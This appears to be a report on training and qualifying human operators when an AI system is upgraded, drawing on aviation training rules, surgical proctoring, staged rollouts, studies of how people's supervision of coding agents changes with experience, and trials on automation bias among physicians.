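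| Helicopters | Accidents in 2007 | Accidents per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Robinson R-22 and R-44 | 54 | 10.48 |
| Enstrom 280 and Schweizer 269, also common in training | 18 | 11.66 |
| Bell 206, Bell 47G and Hiller UH-12E, with similar rotors | 49 | 7.44 |

Twelve years after the rule, the Robinsons had about the same accident rate as other training helicopters. The small difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance, because the comparison group had only 18 accidents. The FAA adds that, counted alone, the R-22 would have had a higher rate than the others.

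The strongest evidence for SFAR 73 comes from an FAA review of nearly 100 R-22 accidents from 2005 to 2008. None involved the hazards that the rule's training was meant to address: low rotor speed, near-weightless flight and the rotor hub hitting its shaft.

But other things changed besides training. In January 1995 the FAA had sent a warning to every licensed helicopter pilot and restricted Robinson flights in turbulence. Robinson later made modifications, including more powerful engines and a mandatory governor, a device that controls rotor speed. Because the governor acts directly on one of the hazards, it may have prevented some accidents regardless of the pilot's experience. The FAA does not attribute the whole improvement to SFAR 73.

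AIN (2016) counted 16 fatal crashes of US-registered MU-2s in the eight years before SFAR 108 and three in the eight years after. Deaths fell from 35 to 12. The FAA (2016) counted two fatal accidents and five deaths after the rule. AIN's total includes a crash in Canada that killed seven people, which would account for the difference. There were four non-fatal accidents before the rule and five after.

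These counts can't be turned into reliable rates. The FAA's *MU-2B Series Airplane Safety Evaluation Report* (2005) states that the agency had no estimate of the fleet's flight hours. The fleet shrank from more than 350 aircraft to about 300, too little to explain a fall from 16 fatal crashes to three, but owners may also have flown each aircraft less.

The timing makes it even harder to credit the rule. An FAA official told FlightGlobal that special training begun in 2006 had reduced fatal accidents. There had been ten fatal accidents in the 30 months before the FAA's 2005 review. But only about 6 per cent of MU-2 pilots had taken the new course when the first public consultation on the rule closed. Accidents had also fallen after earlier FAA reviews in 1984 and 1996, then increased again in the two years before the 2005 review. Regulators tend to step in after an unusually bad period, and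 accidents often fall afterwards even if nothing changes.

SFAR 108 also required a standard checklist, and a working autopilot for most single-pilot flights. A comparison with Europe further supports training on the specific aircraft. Pilots there needed a separate qualification to fly the MU-2, and it had an excellent record, according to Flying's *The Human Factor* (2011). However, the column gives no rates for Europe, and pilots there may have differed in other ways.

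Together, the two cases are fairly good evidence for preparing people on the particular aircraft they will fly, but they offer little support for any exact number of hours because the FAA never compared pilots who had met different thresholds.

### Rules that went out of date

Both aviation rules eventually required training that the FAA no longer recommended. SFAR 108, the MU-2 regulation, specified the details of each practice manoeuvre. In 2012 the FAA changed its advice on recovering from a stall, in which the wings lose lift, and told pilots to lower the nose firmly even if they lost more height. SFAR 108 still required them to lose as little height as possible. The FAA corrected this in 2016, four years after the manufacturer had asked for the change.

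The FAA then moved the detailed manoeuvres into guidance, which it can revise more quickly, and left the required hours in the regulation. SFAR 73 had a similar problem, because it required lessons on near-weightless flight although other FAA directives barred pilots from entering it deliberately. The FAA removed those lessons in 2024. It also gave the rule an expiry date so it could review the requirements before making them permanent.

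A deployer can divide its own rule, like its course material, into a part that lasts and a part that changes with each new model. The lasting part might require every operator to pass a test on the current system before working alone, while the changing part lists the test cases.

### Supervising the first real cases

Hospitals commonly have an experienced surgeon, called a proctor, attend a colleague's first operations with a surgical robot before letting her use it unsupervised. She may have done the same operation by hand for years, so the proctor mainly checks how she handles the robot. The number of supervised operations varies between hospitals, and a proctor with doubts can recommend more. Proctoring is established professional practice, but that is not evidence of how many supervised operations are safest.

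SFAR 108 sets an equivalent rule for pilots. Someone who has not yet qualified on the MU-2 may handle the controls only with a qualified pilot in command at a pilot's station, and the aircraft may not carry passengers or cargo. This lets the trainee practice in the real aircraft while limiting how many people a mistake could endanger.

The accounting firm could introduce its new system in three stages. At first the bookkeeper works on copies of real invoices, and the system cannot send anything. Next she handles live invoices while a colleague approves each payment and letter before it goes out. She then works alone, and the colleague checks a sample. The middle stage matters most with an agent, because a review at the end of the week may be too late to recover a payment.

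The supervising colleague needs to know the new system well. An MU-2 instructor must have 300 hours in command of the aircraft, or 100 hours and extensive simulator teaching. Previously, five hours in the aircraft were enough. But when a new AI model arrives, nobody in the firm has any experience with it, so the firm has to create its first supervisors.

### Starting with a small group

A phased rollout can produce those supervisors. The US State Department first tested its internal chatbot, StateChat, with a small group of specialists. Federal News Network reports that more than 60,000 people now use it, at 97 per cent of the department's posts. Amy Ritualo, the department's acting chief data and AI officer, said that asking users for feedback was integral to the expansion. An official from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, advised starting with a low-risk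 use.

StateChat's rollout shows that an organisation can start with a few users and still reach tens of thousands. It is unclear whether the first phase prevented mistakes, because the officials gave no error figures and spoke at a panel sponsored by a software supplier. StateChat also mainly analyses information for staff, so it provides little evidence about systems that act by themselves.

A deployer can learn more from a rollout by setting a condition for each expansion. The accounting firm might start with three bookkeepers and add the next ten only if the three catch at least 18 of 20 planted errors and can stop a payment in time. The first phase offers much less protection if the firm expands on a fixed date regardless of the results. The first group should include some ordinary users, as in any trial of an upgrade.

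### Sign-off by senior staff

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon's website and shopping app had failed earlier that month, and customers could not check out or see prices. The newspaper cited an internal email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, and a briefing that described a "trend of incidents" linked partly to AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated the requirement as fact.

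Amazon disputed this account. It told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes, that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that none involved code written by AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). The email might have described a plan that Amazon later dropped, or the newspaper might have misread it. The case is therefore not reliable evidence that a large company has adopted a sign-off rule, still less that such a rule worked.

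The dispute shows why a rule must define what needs approval. If Amazon's account is right, one incident involved AI in some way other than writing the code, so a rule that covered only AI-written code would have missed it. For the accounting firm, "AI-assisted" might need to include a payment that the bookkeeper types herself on the system's advice.

Sign-off also takes reviewers' time. Suppose five junior engineers each submit 40 AI-assisted changes a day, and a careful review takes three minutes. One senior engineer would need ten hours a day to review them all. She would probably start to skim, and her approval would add delay without much protection. The firm can avoid this by requiring sign-off only for changes that could do serious harm or would be hard to undo, and only until each junior engineer has passed a test.

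### Access to the most capable models

The reported conditions for using restricted models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber concern the customer's identity or line of work. They do not include a test of whether the individual operator can supervise the model, although the developers may sometimes assess this.

Checks on identity and purpose are meant to keep the model away from people who would misuse it, but they do much less to prevent accidents by honest users. A security company with a legitimate reason to test its client's network may give the job to an employee who does not notice when the agent moves on to someone else's network. A deployer should therefore not treat admission to an access programme as proof that its staff are ready, and it needs its own rule for which of them may use the model.

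### When experience makes supervision looser

Experience can also make operators less safe. It can entrench habits from an old system, as happened in the assembly-line game when the AI's errors moved to different objects, or lead them to relax because the system has rarely failed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence on the second problem. The company analysed millions of interactions with its AI models, including many with Claude Code, its coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

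According to Blockchain News, the study found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work the agent does after one instruction), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop reviewing each action and intervene only when needed. Interruptions nearly doubled with experience, but that is only four more in every 100 turns. The Decoder gave the increase less weight, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

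Experienced users could interrupt more often per turn and still supervise each action less if they give the agent longer tasks. Suppose the agent takes ten actions per turn for a new user and 20 for an experienced one. In 100 turns, the new user interrupts five times in 1,000 actions. The experienced user interrupts nine times in 2,000, or 4.5 times per 1,000. The study's interruption rate also does not show whether people stopped the agent at the right moments or missed important errors.

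Approving every action does not prove that an operator is supervising carefully. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests, and suggests that manual review can become a habit. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate is not necessarily a mistake. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when people use it for longer tasks, so its claim that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested needs independent confirmation.

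Because of that change, new users on several Claude Code plans no longer start by approving each action themselves. A deployer that wants beginners to work under closer supervision has to change the default.

The longest stretches of work by Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, and the increase was smooth across model releases. If most users had returned to close supervision whenever a new model arrived, we might expect a dip after each release. The trend therefore suggests that people carried their trust from one model to the next, but the evidence is weak because it covers only the very longest stretches and does not follow individual users.

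The usual reply to the objection about habits from the old system is to require experience on the new one. A bookkeeper who has approved 10,000 entries on last year's model should still have to pass the test on this year's, although her experience may let her take a shorter course. SFAR 73 likewise counts hours in the R-22 and R-44 separately.

But the reply does not address operators who relax as they get used to the new system, and more hours may make this worse. They need regular checks after they qualify, such as a few planted errors each month. The MU-2 rule also requires yearly training and a check of every pilot, including those with thousands of hours.

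### The cost of keeping people out

A strict rule can leave a firm without enough qualified people. The FAA first planned to give MU-2 pilots 180 days to complete training. A commenter pointed out that the country had only three qualified instructors and one simulator, and the FAA extended the period to a year. It judged the delay acceptable partly because many pilots were already training voluntarily.

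AI deployers face this problem more often because their systems change so quickly. Suppose each upgrade sends the bookkeeper back to three weeks of supervised work. If the firm switched models every seven weeks, the median time that leading models stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index, she would be supervised for three weeks out of every seven. An upgrade should therefore end an operator's permission to work alone only if it changes what operators need to know, which the firm can find out with the untrained trial described earlier.

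A rule that requires experience must also give beginners a way to get it. SFAR 73 lets pilots who lack the 200 hours qualify with ten hours of lessons and an instructor's sign-off. Without such a route, the same few senior people would do all the work on the new system, and nobody could replace them when they left. Staff who are shut out may also turn to an unapproved chatbot, which the firm cannot supervise.

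A rule is worth these costs if it could prevent enough harm. The FAA estimated in 2009 that keeping SFAR 73 for ten years would cost about $9.8 million and prevent 22 deaths, with benefits worth $129 million. That estimate assumes that the training works, but the benefits would exceed the costs even if the training prevented only two deaths. A firm that uses a chatbot to reword internal emails would gain far less from a similar rule.

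The firm can lessen this drawback by restricting what beginners may do with the system instead of excluding them from it. On her first day, the bookkeeper could let the new system read invoices and draft letters, while a colleague approves anything sent outside the firm. Once she has passed the test and handled her supervised cases, she could send letters and make small payments alone. A second person would still have to approve large payments, however experienced she became.

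## Teaching operators where the new system succeeds and fails

A bookkeeper needs lessons on what a new AI system gets right and wrong before she can pass a test on it. In one experiment on such lessons, practice on selected cases made people more accurate when they worked with an AI system, but in a companion experiment it made no difference. Neither experiment involved an upgrade, and both concerned one particular system, unlike the general AI courses that researchers have tested in trials with physicians.

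### What operators ask for

For *Hello AI*, Cai and colleagues at Google (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons behind each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the system's strengths and limitations, its medical point of view and what its designers had built it to do best before they used it. They compared this to what they know about a colleague whose second opinion they seek. For example, a doctor who knows that a colleague grades borderline cases severely can allow for this when weighing that colleague's opinion.

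The interviews show what operators want, which may differ from what helps them, as the cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues suggests.

The Google team then tried to write the training that the pathologists had asked for. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) reports that accuracy figures alone did not help, because a pathologist who knows how often the AI is right still doesn't know whether she would do better herself on the case in front of her. The team therefore compared the AI with general pathologists and found that the AI was much better at separating the two lowest grades of cancer. They used this finding to write a rule that starts from the doctor's own impression. A pathologist who is unsure between grade 1 and grade 2 should consider the AI's suggestion carefully if it chooses grade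 1.

Nobody had collected some of the information the pathologists wanted. For example, they asked how the AI handled crushed tissue, but the team had not recorded which samples were crushed. Individual engineers knew about odd errors, such as marking half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy, but nobody had put these errors in one list.

Engineers also gave more useful answers when the team asked questions from the doctor's point of view. One engineer described the model's inputs as "images and metadata", but when asked what a doctor would normally consider that the model does not receive, the engineer explained that it had no information on how the disease had progressed. An accounting firm can similarly ask its supplier what information a bookkeeper normally looks at that the system does not receive.

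Twenty pathologists read the finished slides, then graded biopsies with and without the AI. They received a short reminder each week of the eight-week study, but only nine of the 17 who answered the final survey mentioned the rule about the two lowest grades.

| Pathologists | Accuracy without the AI | Accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the rule | 71% | 78% |
| Did not mention the rule | 69% | 72% |

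The researchers chose this comparison after the study, and it covers only 17 people. Those who remembered the rule may have paid more attention throughout, although the similar scores without the AI make a large difference in skill less likely. One pathologist found the material hard to absorb without seeing how the tools were used, which is a reason to teach through practice.

### Turning mistaken habits into lessons

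*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents IntegrAI, a four-step method for building such practice automatically. It is designed to find the cases where people rely on an AI system when they should not, or ignore it when they should use it.

1. **Record what people do.** Participants work on the same kind of task with and without the AI. The researchers note when they adopt its answer and compare both their own answers and the AI's with the correct ones.
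2. **Find groups of cases where the habit is mistaken.** Software turns each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together. It then searches for neighbourhoods where a different habit would prevent errors.
3. **Describe each group in plain language.** A language model sees 15 examples from inside the group and five from outside, and writes a description. The software looks for cases that do not fit the description, and the language model revises it.
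4. **Teach the rules.** The trainee works through a lesson on each group.

The second step measures the gain from a new rule:

gain = cost of errors with people's present habits − cost of errors if they follow the rule

The software keeps a group only if the gain is large enough, the group is neither too small nor too large, and most of its cases call for the same decision.

In the third step, one group consisted of night-time images of empty highways. The language model's first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather, but not the lack of traffic. The software then found a similar image from outside the group, a busy city street at night. After two revisions, the description specified a clear and uncongested highway.

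An earlier version of the method asked trainees to describe the groups for themselves. Only half did so accurately, and those who did performed better afterwards, so the team began supplying the descriptions.

Each lesson starts with a case. The trainee answers it, and can use the AI's answer if she wants, then learns whether she and the AI were right. Next she sees the rule for that group of cases, how well people and the AI do on them, and a gallery of further examples. At the end she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

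A firm can use a spreadsheet to apply the same idea to an upgrade. It runs the new system on old invoices with known answers, and uses the untrained trial described earlier to see which entries bookkeepers accept out of habit. In the earlier example, the new system failed on 30 of every 1,000 invoices that the bookkeeper had learned to trust. Suppose 25 of those are credit notes, which the system records as ordinary invoices, and it handles three other credit notes correctly. If she enters all credit notes herself, she prevents 25 errors and makes three unnecessary entries.

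She also needs rules for which work she can stop doing, and they must be narrow enough to exclude most of the cases the new system still gets wrong. Suppose the old system's 100 failures were all handwritten invoices, and the new system reads 80 of them correctly. With the earlier payoffs, accepting all 100 would earn her 80 × $0.04 = $3.20 and lose her 20 × $0.16 = $3.20, for no net gain. But if the system reads 68 of the 70 neatly written invoices correctly, accepting only those 70 would earn her a net 68 × $0.04 − 2 × $0.16 = $2.40.

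The operator must also be able to tell which group a case belongs to before she knows the answer. In the IntegrAI experiment on traffic lights, an information card showed participants the AI's accuracy on images without traffic lights. They could not use this figure because they were trying to work out which images had none.

### One success and one null result

In the first experiment, participants had to say whether blurred photographs taken from cars contained a traffic light. An AI system gave its own answer, drew a box around any light it found and showed its confidence. The researchers built ten lessons from the habits of 25 people, then tested new groups of 50 people on 20 images each.

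The second experiment used multiple-choice exam questions from 14 subjects, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as the assistant. GPT-3.5 gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation. Participants took seven lessons and answered 15 questions in each condition. In both experiments, even the people without lessons received the card about the AI. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
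|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Lessons and on-screen advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| On-screen advice only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). Trained participants also used the AI's answer on 25.5 per cent of images instead of 16.5 per cent, and took about two seconds less per image. The lessons made no measurable difference to accuracy on exam questions.

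The traffic-light result supports giving people lessons, but it is less clear that IntegrAI's rules caused the improvement. Another group practised with feedback on cases chosen by an older method, without written rules, and scored 80.4 per cent. That was not significantly better than having no lessons, but the 2.2-point gap between the two kinds of lesson could also be due to chance. A firm that cannot reproduce the full method may still benefit from practice on well-chosen cases.

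The on-screen advice told people when to use or ignore the AI and described the group the case belonged to. MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* reports that people who received advice without training did worse, but this happened only on the exam questions, and the evidence there is weak (corrected p = 0.101). On the traffic light task, people who had only the advice scored higher than those with neither advice nor lessons, though not significantly. The results give a deployer no good reason to replace lessons with pop-up advice.

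Both experiments were published in 2023, so they involved older AI systems. The participants were paid online workers, who may differ from professionals with years of practice. The researchers tested them soon after the lessons, so the results do not show how much they would remember a month later.

### When the AI is far ahead

Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons why the lessons did not help with exam questions. On those questions, the AI was about 20 percentage points more accurate than people working alone, whereas on traffic lights the two were almost equally accurate. Some of GPT-3.5's explanations also described a question as unanswerable from the information given, which may already have warned people not to trust the answer. The experiment cannot separate these reasons, because everyone who used the AI saw its explanations.

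The first reason matters for capability jumps, which can leave operators far behind the system. A large gap does not by itself remove the room for improvement. If the mistakes of people and the AI were unrelated, people would have been right and the AI wrong on about 14 per cent of the exam questions (0.271 × 0.528) and 16 per cent of the traffic-light images (0.210 × 0.785). In principle, choosing perfectly between their answers could have helped almost as much on the exam questions as on the traffic-light images.

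An operator has to choose between the AI's answer and her own before she knows which is right, so a rule that tells her to trust her own judgement on a group of cases helps only if she is more accurate than the AI on that group as a whole. Suppose a new system answers 90 per cent of tax questions correctly, but only 70 per cent of those about foreign property. A bookkeeper who answers 55 per cent of the foreign-property questions correctly will make more mistakes if she overrides the system on them, even though she has learned where it is weak.

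Lessons on the system's weak points can still help an operator if they give her something better to do than guess, such as looking up the rule or sending the question to a specialist. Invoices are easier to check because she can open the document and read the amount herself, however capable the system is. Before writing a lesson, a deployer should therefore check that operators have a reliable way to find the right answer. If they do not, the firm may need a second reviewer or a limit on what the system may do.

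The second reason suggests a test that a firm can run on its old cases. It can separate the answers in which the system expresses doubt from the rest, and compare the error rates of the two groups. If the system is wrong in 40 per cent of the answers that express doubt and 3 per cent of the others, operators should learn to take such doubt seriously. If the two rates are similar, they should learn to ignore it. The firm should repeat the test after each upgrade, because the new model may express doubt differently.

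### What operators learn without lessons

People learn about an AI system by using it, but their expectations change slowly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 people three kinds of task with a simulated AI assistant. The assistant was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel planning and 90 per cent on questions about pictures. Each person did ten trials of each task, in random order. After every trial, they saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

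Participants carried their expectations about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Someone who ended a task with an estimate 10 points higher than another person's began the next about 3 points higher, although the AI's accuracy on one task gave no information about its accuracy on the next. Within a task, participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, would require. People handed more decisions to the AI when they believed it was accurate. Those who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly started out more optimistic about its accuracy.

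Operators who learn slowly after an upgrade could accept more wrong entries before they stop relying on the system. Suppose the bookkeeper believes that the new system is right on 95 per cent of credit notes, as firmly as if she had seen 19 successes and one failure. The system then fails on every credit note she sees. At the earlier payoffs, she should stop accepting its entries once her estimate falls below 80 per cent. If she followed Bayes' rule, she would stop after four failures, when her estimate would be 19 ÷ 24, or 79 per cent. If she lowered her estimate by only half as much as the rule requires after each failure, she would need ten.

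In a lesson, she can see all ten of those failures within fifteen minutes, but on the job she may not find out about them until the audit.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the data from the same 240 people and found that 67.3 per cent of estimates stayed exactly the same after feedback, which the average does not show. People were more likely to change an estimate after a surprising result, and the changes they made were close in size to what Bayes' rule requires. It is unclear how often people had failed to learn, because some may have changed their minds slightly without bothering to move the slider.

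In these experiments the task changed but the assistant stayed the same, so they are only indirect evidence about upgrades. If people see a new model with a familiar name as the same assistant, they may carry over their expectations even more strongly. Trainers could begin with the most surprising failures and show a running count, such as "wrong on 9 of 10 credit notes", so that trainees do not have to keep count themselves. Biswas and colleagues suggest testing cumulative summaries like this but have not yet tested them.

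People adapt more readily when they can see immediately whether a change has worked. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator. Participants used either OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, without knowing which. Everyone had at least ten attempts and could compare each result with the target picture.

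People using DALL-E 3 produced closer matches than people using DALL-E 2, and their prompts were 24 per cent longer. When the researchers reran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3, the matches improved by only about half as much. The other half of the improvement came from how people wrote their prompts for the stronger model. Those prompts brought no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, so the extra detail helped only when the model could use it.

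Participants adapted through trial and error within a single session, and the researchers found no sign that only the most skilled did so. Automatic prompt rewriting did not replace this adaptation. When another AI model silently rewrote a third group's prompts before DALL-E 3 received them, the stronger model lost 58 per cent of its advantage, often because the rewriting added details that people had not asked for.

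Each person used only one model, so nobody had to overcome habits from an earlier one. People who have spent a year writing prompts for one system might adapt more slowly. The total improvement was also modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Still, a firm that copies its old prompts into a new system may lose some of the benefit it paid for. It can check by giving operators half an hour to rewrite their most-used prompts and compare the results with those from the old prompts.

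### Practice on planted errors and in simulators

Ordinary work provides too few examples of rare failures, so planted errors are useful in lessons as well as in tests. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags during live work, then tells the screener whether she caught them. For AI systems, the closest evidence is the traffic-light experiment, but its lessons used the AI's own mistakes rather than planted ones.

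Where the firm has enough of them, the new system's real mistakes are better training examples than planted ones. Planted errors depend on what the trainer can imagine, and a trainer who knows the old system well may plant the old system's mistakes. Planted errors are most useful for failures that are too rare or too damaging to wait for, such as a payment to a fraudster's account.

A practice batch needs correct entries as well as planted errors, and some of the correct entries should look suspicious. Otherwise a bookkeeper could catch every error by rejecting everything. The trainer should count both the errors she misses and the correct entries she rejects. Errors will be far more common in the practice batch than in real work, so the trainer should tell her the real error rate. The final test should use new cases, because she may remember the ones she practised on.

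When the system is an agent, the bookkeeper needs to practise whole tasks with it live in a safe copy of the workplace, so that she learns how it normally behaves. Recordings are more practical for teaching her to catch failures, because the agent may not repeat a mistake when the trainer needs it. The trainer plays back a run in which the agent pays the wrong supplier, and measures how long the bookkeeper takes to notice and press stop.

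That measurement also shows whether stopping the agent is a realistic safeguard. If a payment becomes final after two minutes and most trainees need five to stop the agent, the firm should require approval before payment. Operators will probably react more slowly on the job, since trainees in a simulator expect something to go wrong. None of the experiments above tested simulator training for operators of AI agents, so the case for it depends on aviation practice and the need to rehearse actions that would be dangerous to try for real.

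### A half-day session for one upgrade

The outline below is an illustration that nobody has tested as a whole, and its times are estimates. It assumes that the accounting firm's new system reads invoices, writes to suppliers and makes payments. It also assumes that the firm has already run the system on old invoices, watched a few untrained bookkeepers use it, and chosen three rules: bookkeepers enter credit notes themselves, accept neatly handwritten invoices, and check the supplier's bank details before any payment.

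| Time | Activity | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Read one page on what the system can do, what it cannot see and what it may do without asking | Answers the questions that operators usually ask first |
| 30 minutes | Process 20 old invoices with the new system, without advice | Reveals habits from the old system |
| 60 minutes | Three lessons, each with several cases, immediate feedback and then the rule | Teaches the new errors and the new successes |
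| 15 minutes | Break | |
| 30 minutes | Rewrite two commonly used prompts and compare the results with the old ones | Adapts instructions to the new system |
| 40 minutes | Supervise the agent in a safe copy of the workplace, stop a wrong payment and correct a letter | Rehearses actions that the old system did not require |
| 40 minutes | Review 80 new entries, 20 of them with planted errors | Tests whether she can apply the rules |
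| 10 minutes | Go through the test results and arrange the supervised cases | Decides what she may do next |

To pass, the bookkeeper must catch at least 18 of the 20 errors and reject no more than six of the 60 correct entries. The firm sets the second limit according to how much time it can spare for needless checks. If she fails, she repeats the lessons for the errors she missed and takes the test again with different entries.

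The firm could give her two or three practice cases each week for the first two months, chosen from the groups she found hardest. It should not rely on a summary sheet, since nearly half of the surveyed pathologists did not mention the main rule after eight weeks of written reminders. If a later update fixes the credit note problem, the firm has to remove that lesson and tell everyone who took it, or they will keep entering credit notes by hand unnecessarily.

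## Checking whether general AI courses make operators safer

Lessons about one system's errors go out of date when the firm changes models. A deployer can also teach *AI literacy*, general knowledge of how AI systems work, what they can do and how they fail. This knowledge should still apply after an upgrade, but it only makes operators safer if it helps them catch errors. There is little evidence that it does. In three trials with physicians, every participant had already taken a course, so the results can't be used to measure what the course added. Experiments that compared training with no training had mixed results, and none followed people through an upgrade.

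### What an AI literacy course contains

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) cites a review that divides AI literacy into four parts: understanding AI, using it, evaluating its output critically, and ethics. Trainees in a chatbot course typically learn that the underlying language model predicts the next fragment of text, which helps explain why it can give fluent but false answers. They also learn how to write prompts and check answers.

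Courses range from a four-minute text to 20 hours of instruction, and some cover a particular product. The registration of one of the physician trials, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), describes at least ten hours of training in using ChatGPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating output. Such a course is still much broader than lessons on one system's errors. It would teach a bookkeeper that AI systems make mistakes, but not that her firm's new system records credit notes as ordinary invoices.

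### Three trials with trained physicians

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer science professor at the Lahore University of Management Sciences, and his colleagues ran three randomised trials with physicians in Pakistan. The physicians read short descriptions of patients, named the most likely diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers against an expert rubric.

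The first trial tested access to an AI system. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 physicians completed AI training, and researchers then randomly chose which of them could use a language model (GPT-4o) alongside conventional resources. Each physician had 75 minutes for up to six cases, and 58 finished. Those with GPT-4o scored 71.4 per cent on average, against 42.6 per cent for those without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) of 22.8 to 32.2. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

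GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it (95 per cent interval 5.5 to 17.5), so on average they would have done better by copying its answers. But in 31 per cent of cases the physicians outperformed the AI, according to LUMS. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. Ideally, a course would help physicians recognise such cases and follow the AI more often in other cases.

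The second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested the effect of flawed advice on 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. They judged six cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. This group scored 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for the physicians who received error-free advice. They chose the correct leading diagnosis in 76.1 per cent of cases, against 90.5 per cent for the other group. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

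The third trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested whether on-screen cues help physicians notice bad advice. All 72 participants had AI training and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and a colour-coded rating of each suggestion. The researchers averaged this rating from three language models of different families rather than taking it from ChatGPT itself.

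According to Syfrah's *NCT07328815* (2026), a copy of the trial's registry record, a red cue meant a rating below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant a rating at or above that level, and green meant a rating of 100 per cent. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher.

| Trial | Physicians | Comparison | Difference in score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to AI | 58 | GPT-4o and conventional resources, against conventional resources only | +27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2) |
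| Flawed advice | 44 | Errors in three of six suggestions, against no errors | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| On-screen cues | 72 | Cues, against no cues, with errors in three of six suggestions for everyone | +7.6 points (1.4 to 13.9) |

### What the physician trials can show

None of these trials measures the effect of training, because none included untrained physicians. The access trial measures how much GPT-4o helped physicians who had taken a course. The researchers conclude that the trial underscores a "critical need for AI education", but untrained physicians might have gained just as much.

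Comparing the Pakistani trial with an earlier American one cannot show what the course contributed. In the American trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that physicians scored 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent with conventional resources, a difference of 2 points (95 per cent interval −4 to 8). *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a later simulation study, raises the possibility that physicians gain more from AI when they also receive AI-literacy training. But physicians without AI scored 74 per cent in the American trial and 42.6 per cent in Pakistan, so the Pakistani physicians had far more room to improve. The trials also used different AI models.

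The flawed-advice trial is weaker evidence of automation bias than it appears. When the researchers replaced correct suggestions with wrong ones, they also removed the help the correct ones would have given. Suppose a physician scores 90 per cent with good advice and 60 per cent unaided. If the advice is wrong in three of her six cases and she ignores it each time, she averages 75 per cent, a fall of 15 points without any automation bias.

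In the access trial, GPT-4o raised physicians' scores by 27.5 points. Losing that benefit in half the cases would lower scores by about 14 points, which is how much they fell in the flawed-advice trial. This may be a coincidence, since the trials involved different groups of physicians and may have differed in their cases and scoring. Some physicians probably did accept wrong suggestions, but measuring how much harm this did would have required a third group that judged the same cases without AI.

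A study of radiologists gives stronger evidence that people follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Losing good advice can hardly explain the whole drop, unless these readers would have been right only a fifth of the time without suggestions. Very experienced readers dropped from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Knowledge of the field therefore seems to protect people, though far from completely, but the experiment did not test whether an AI course does the same.

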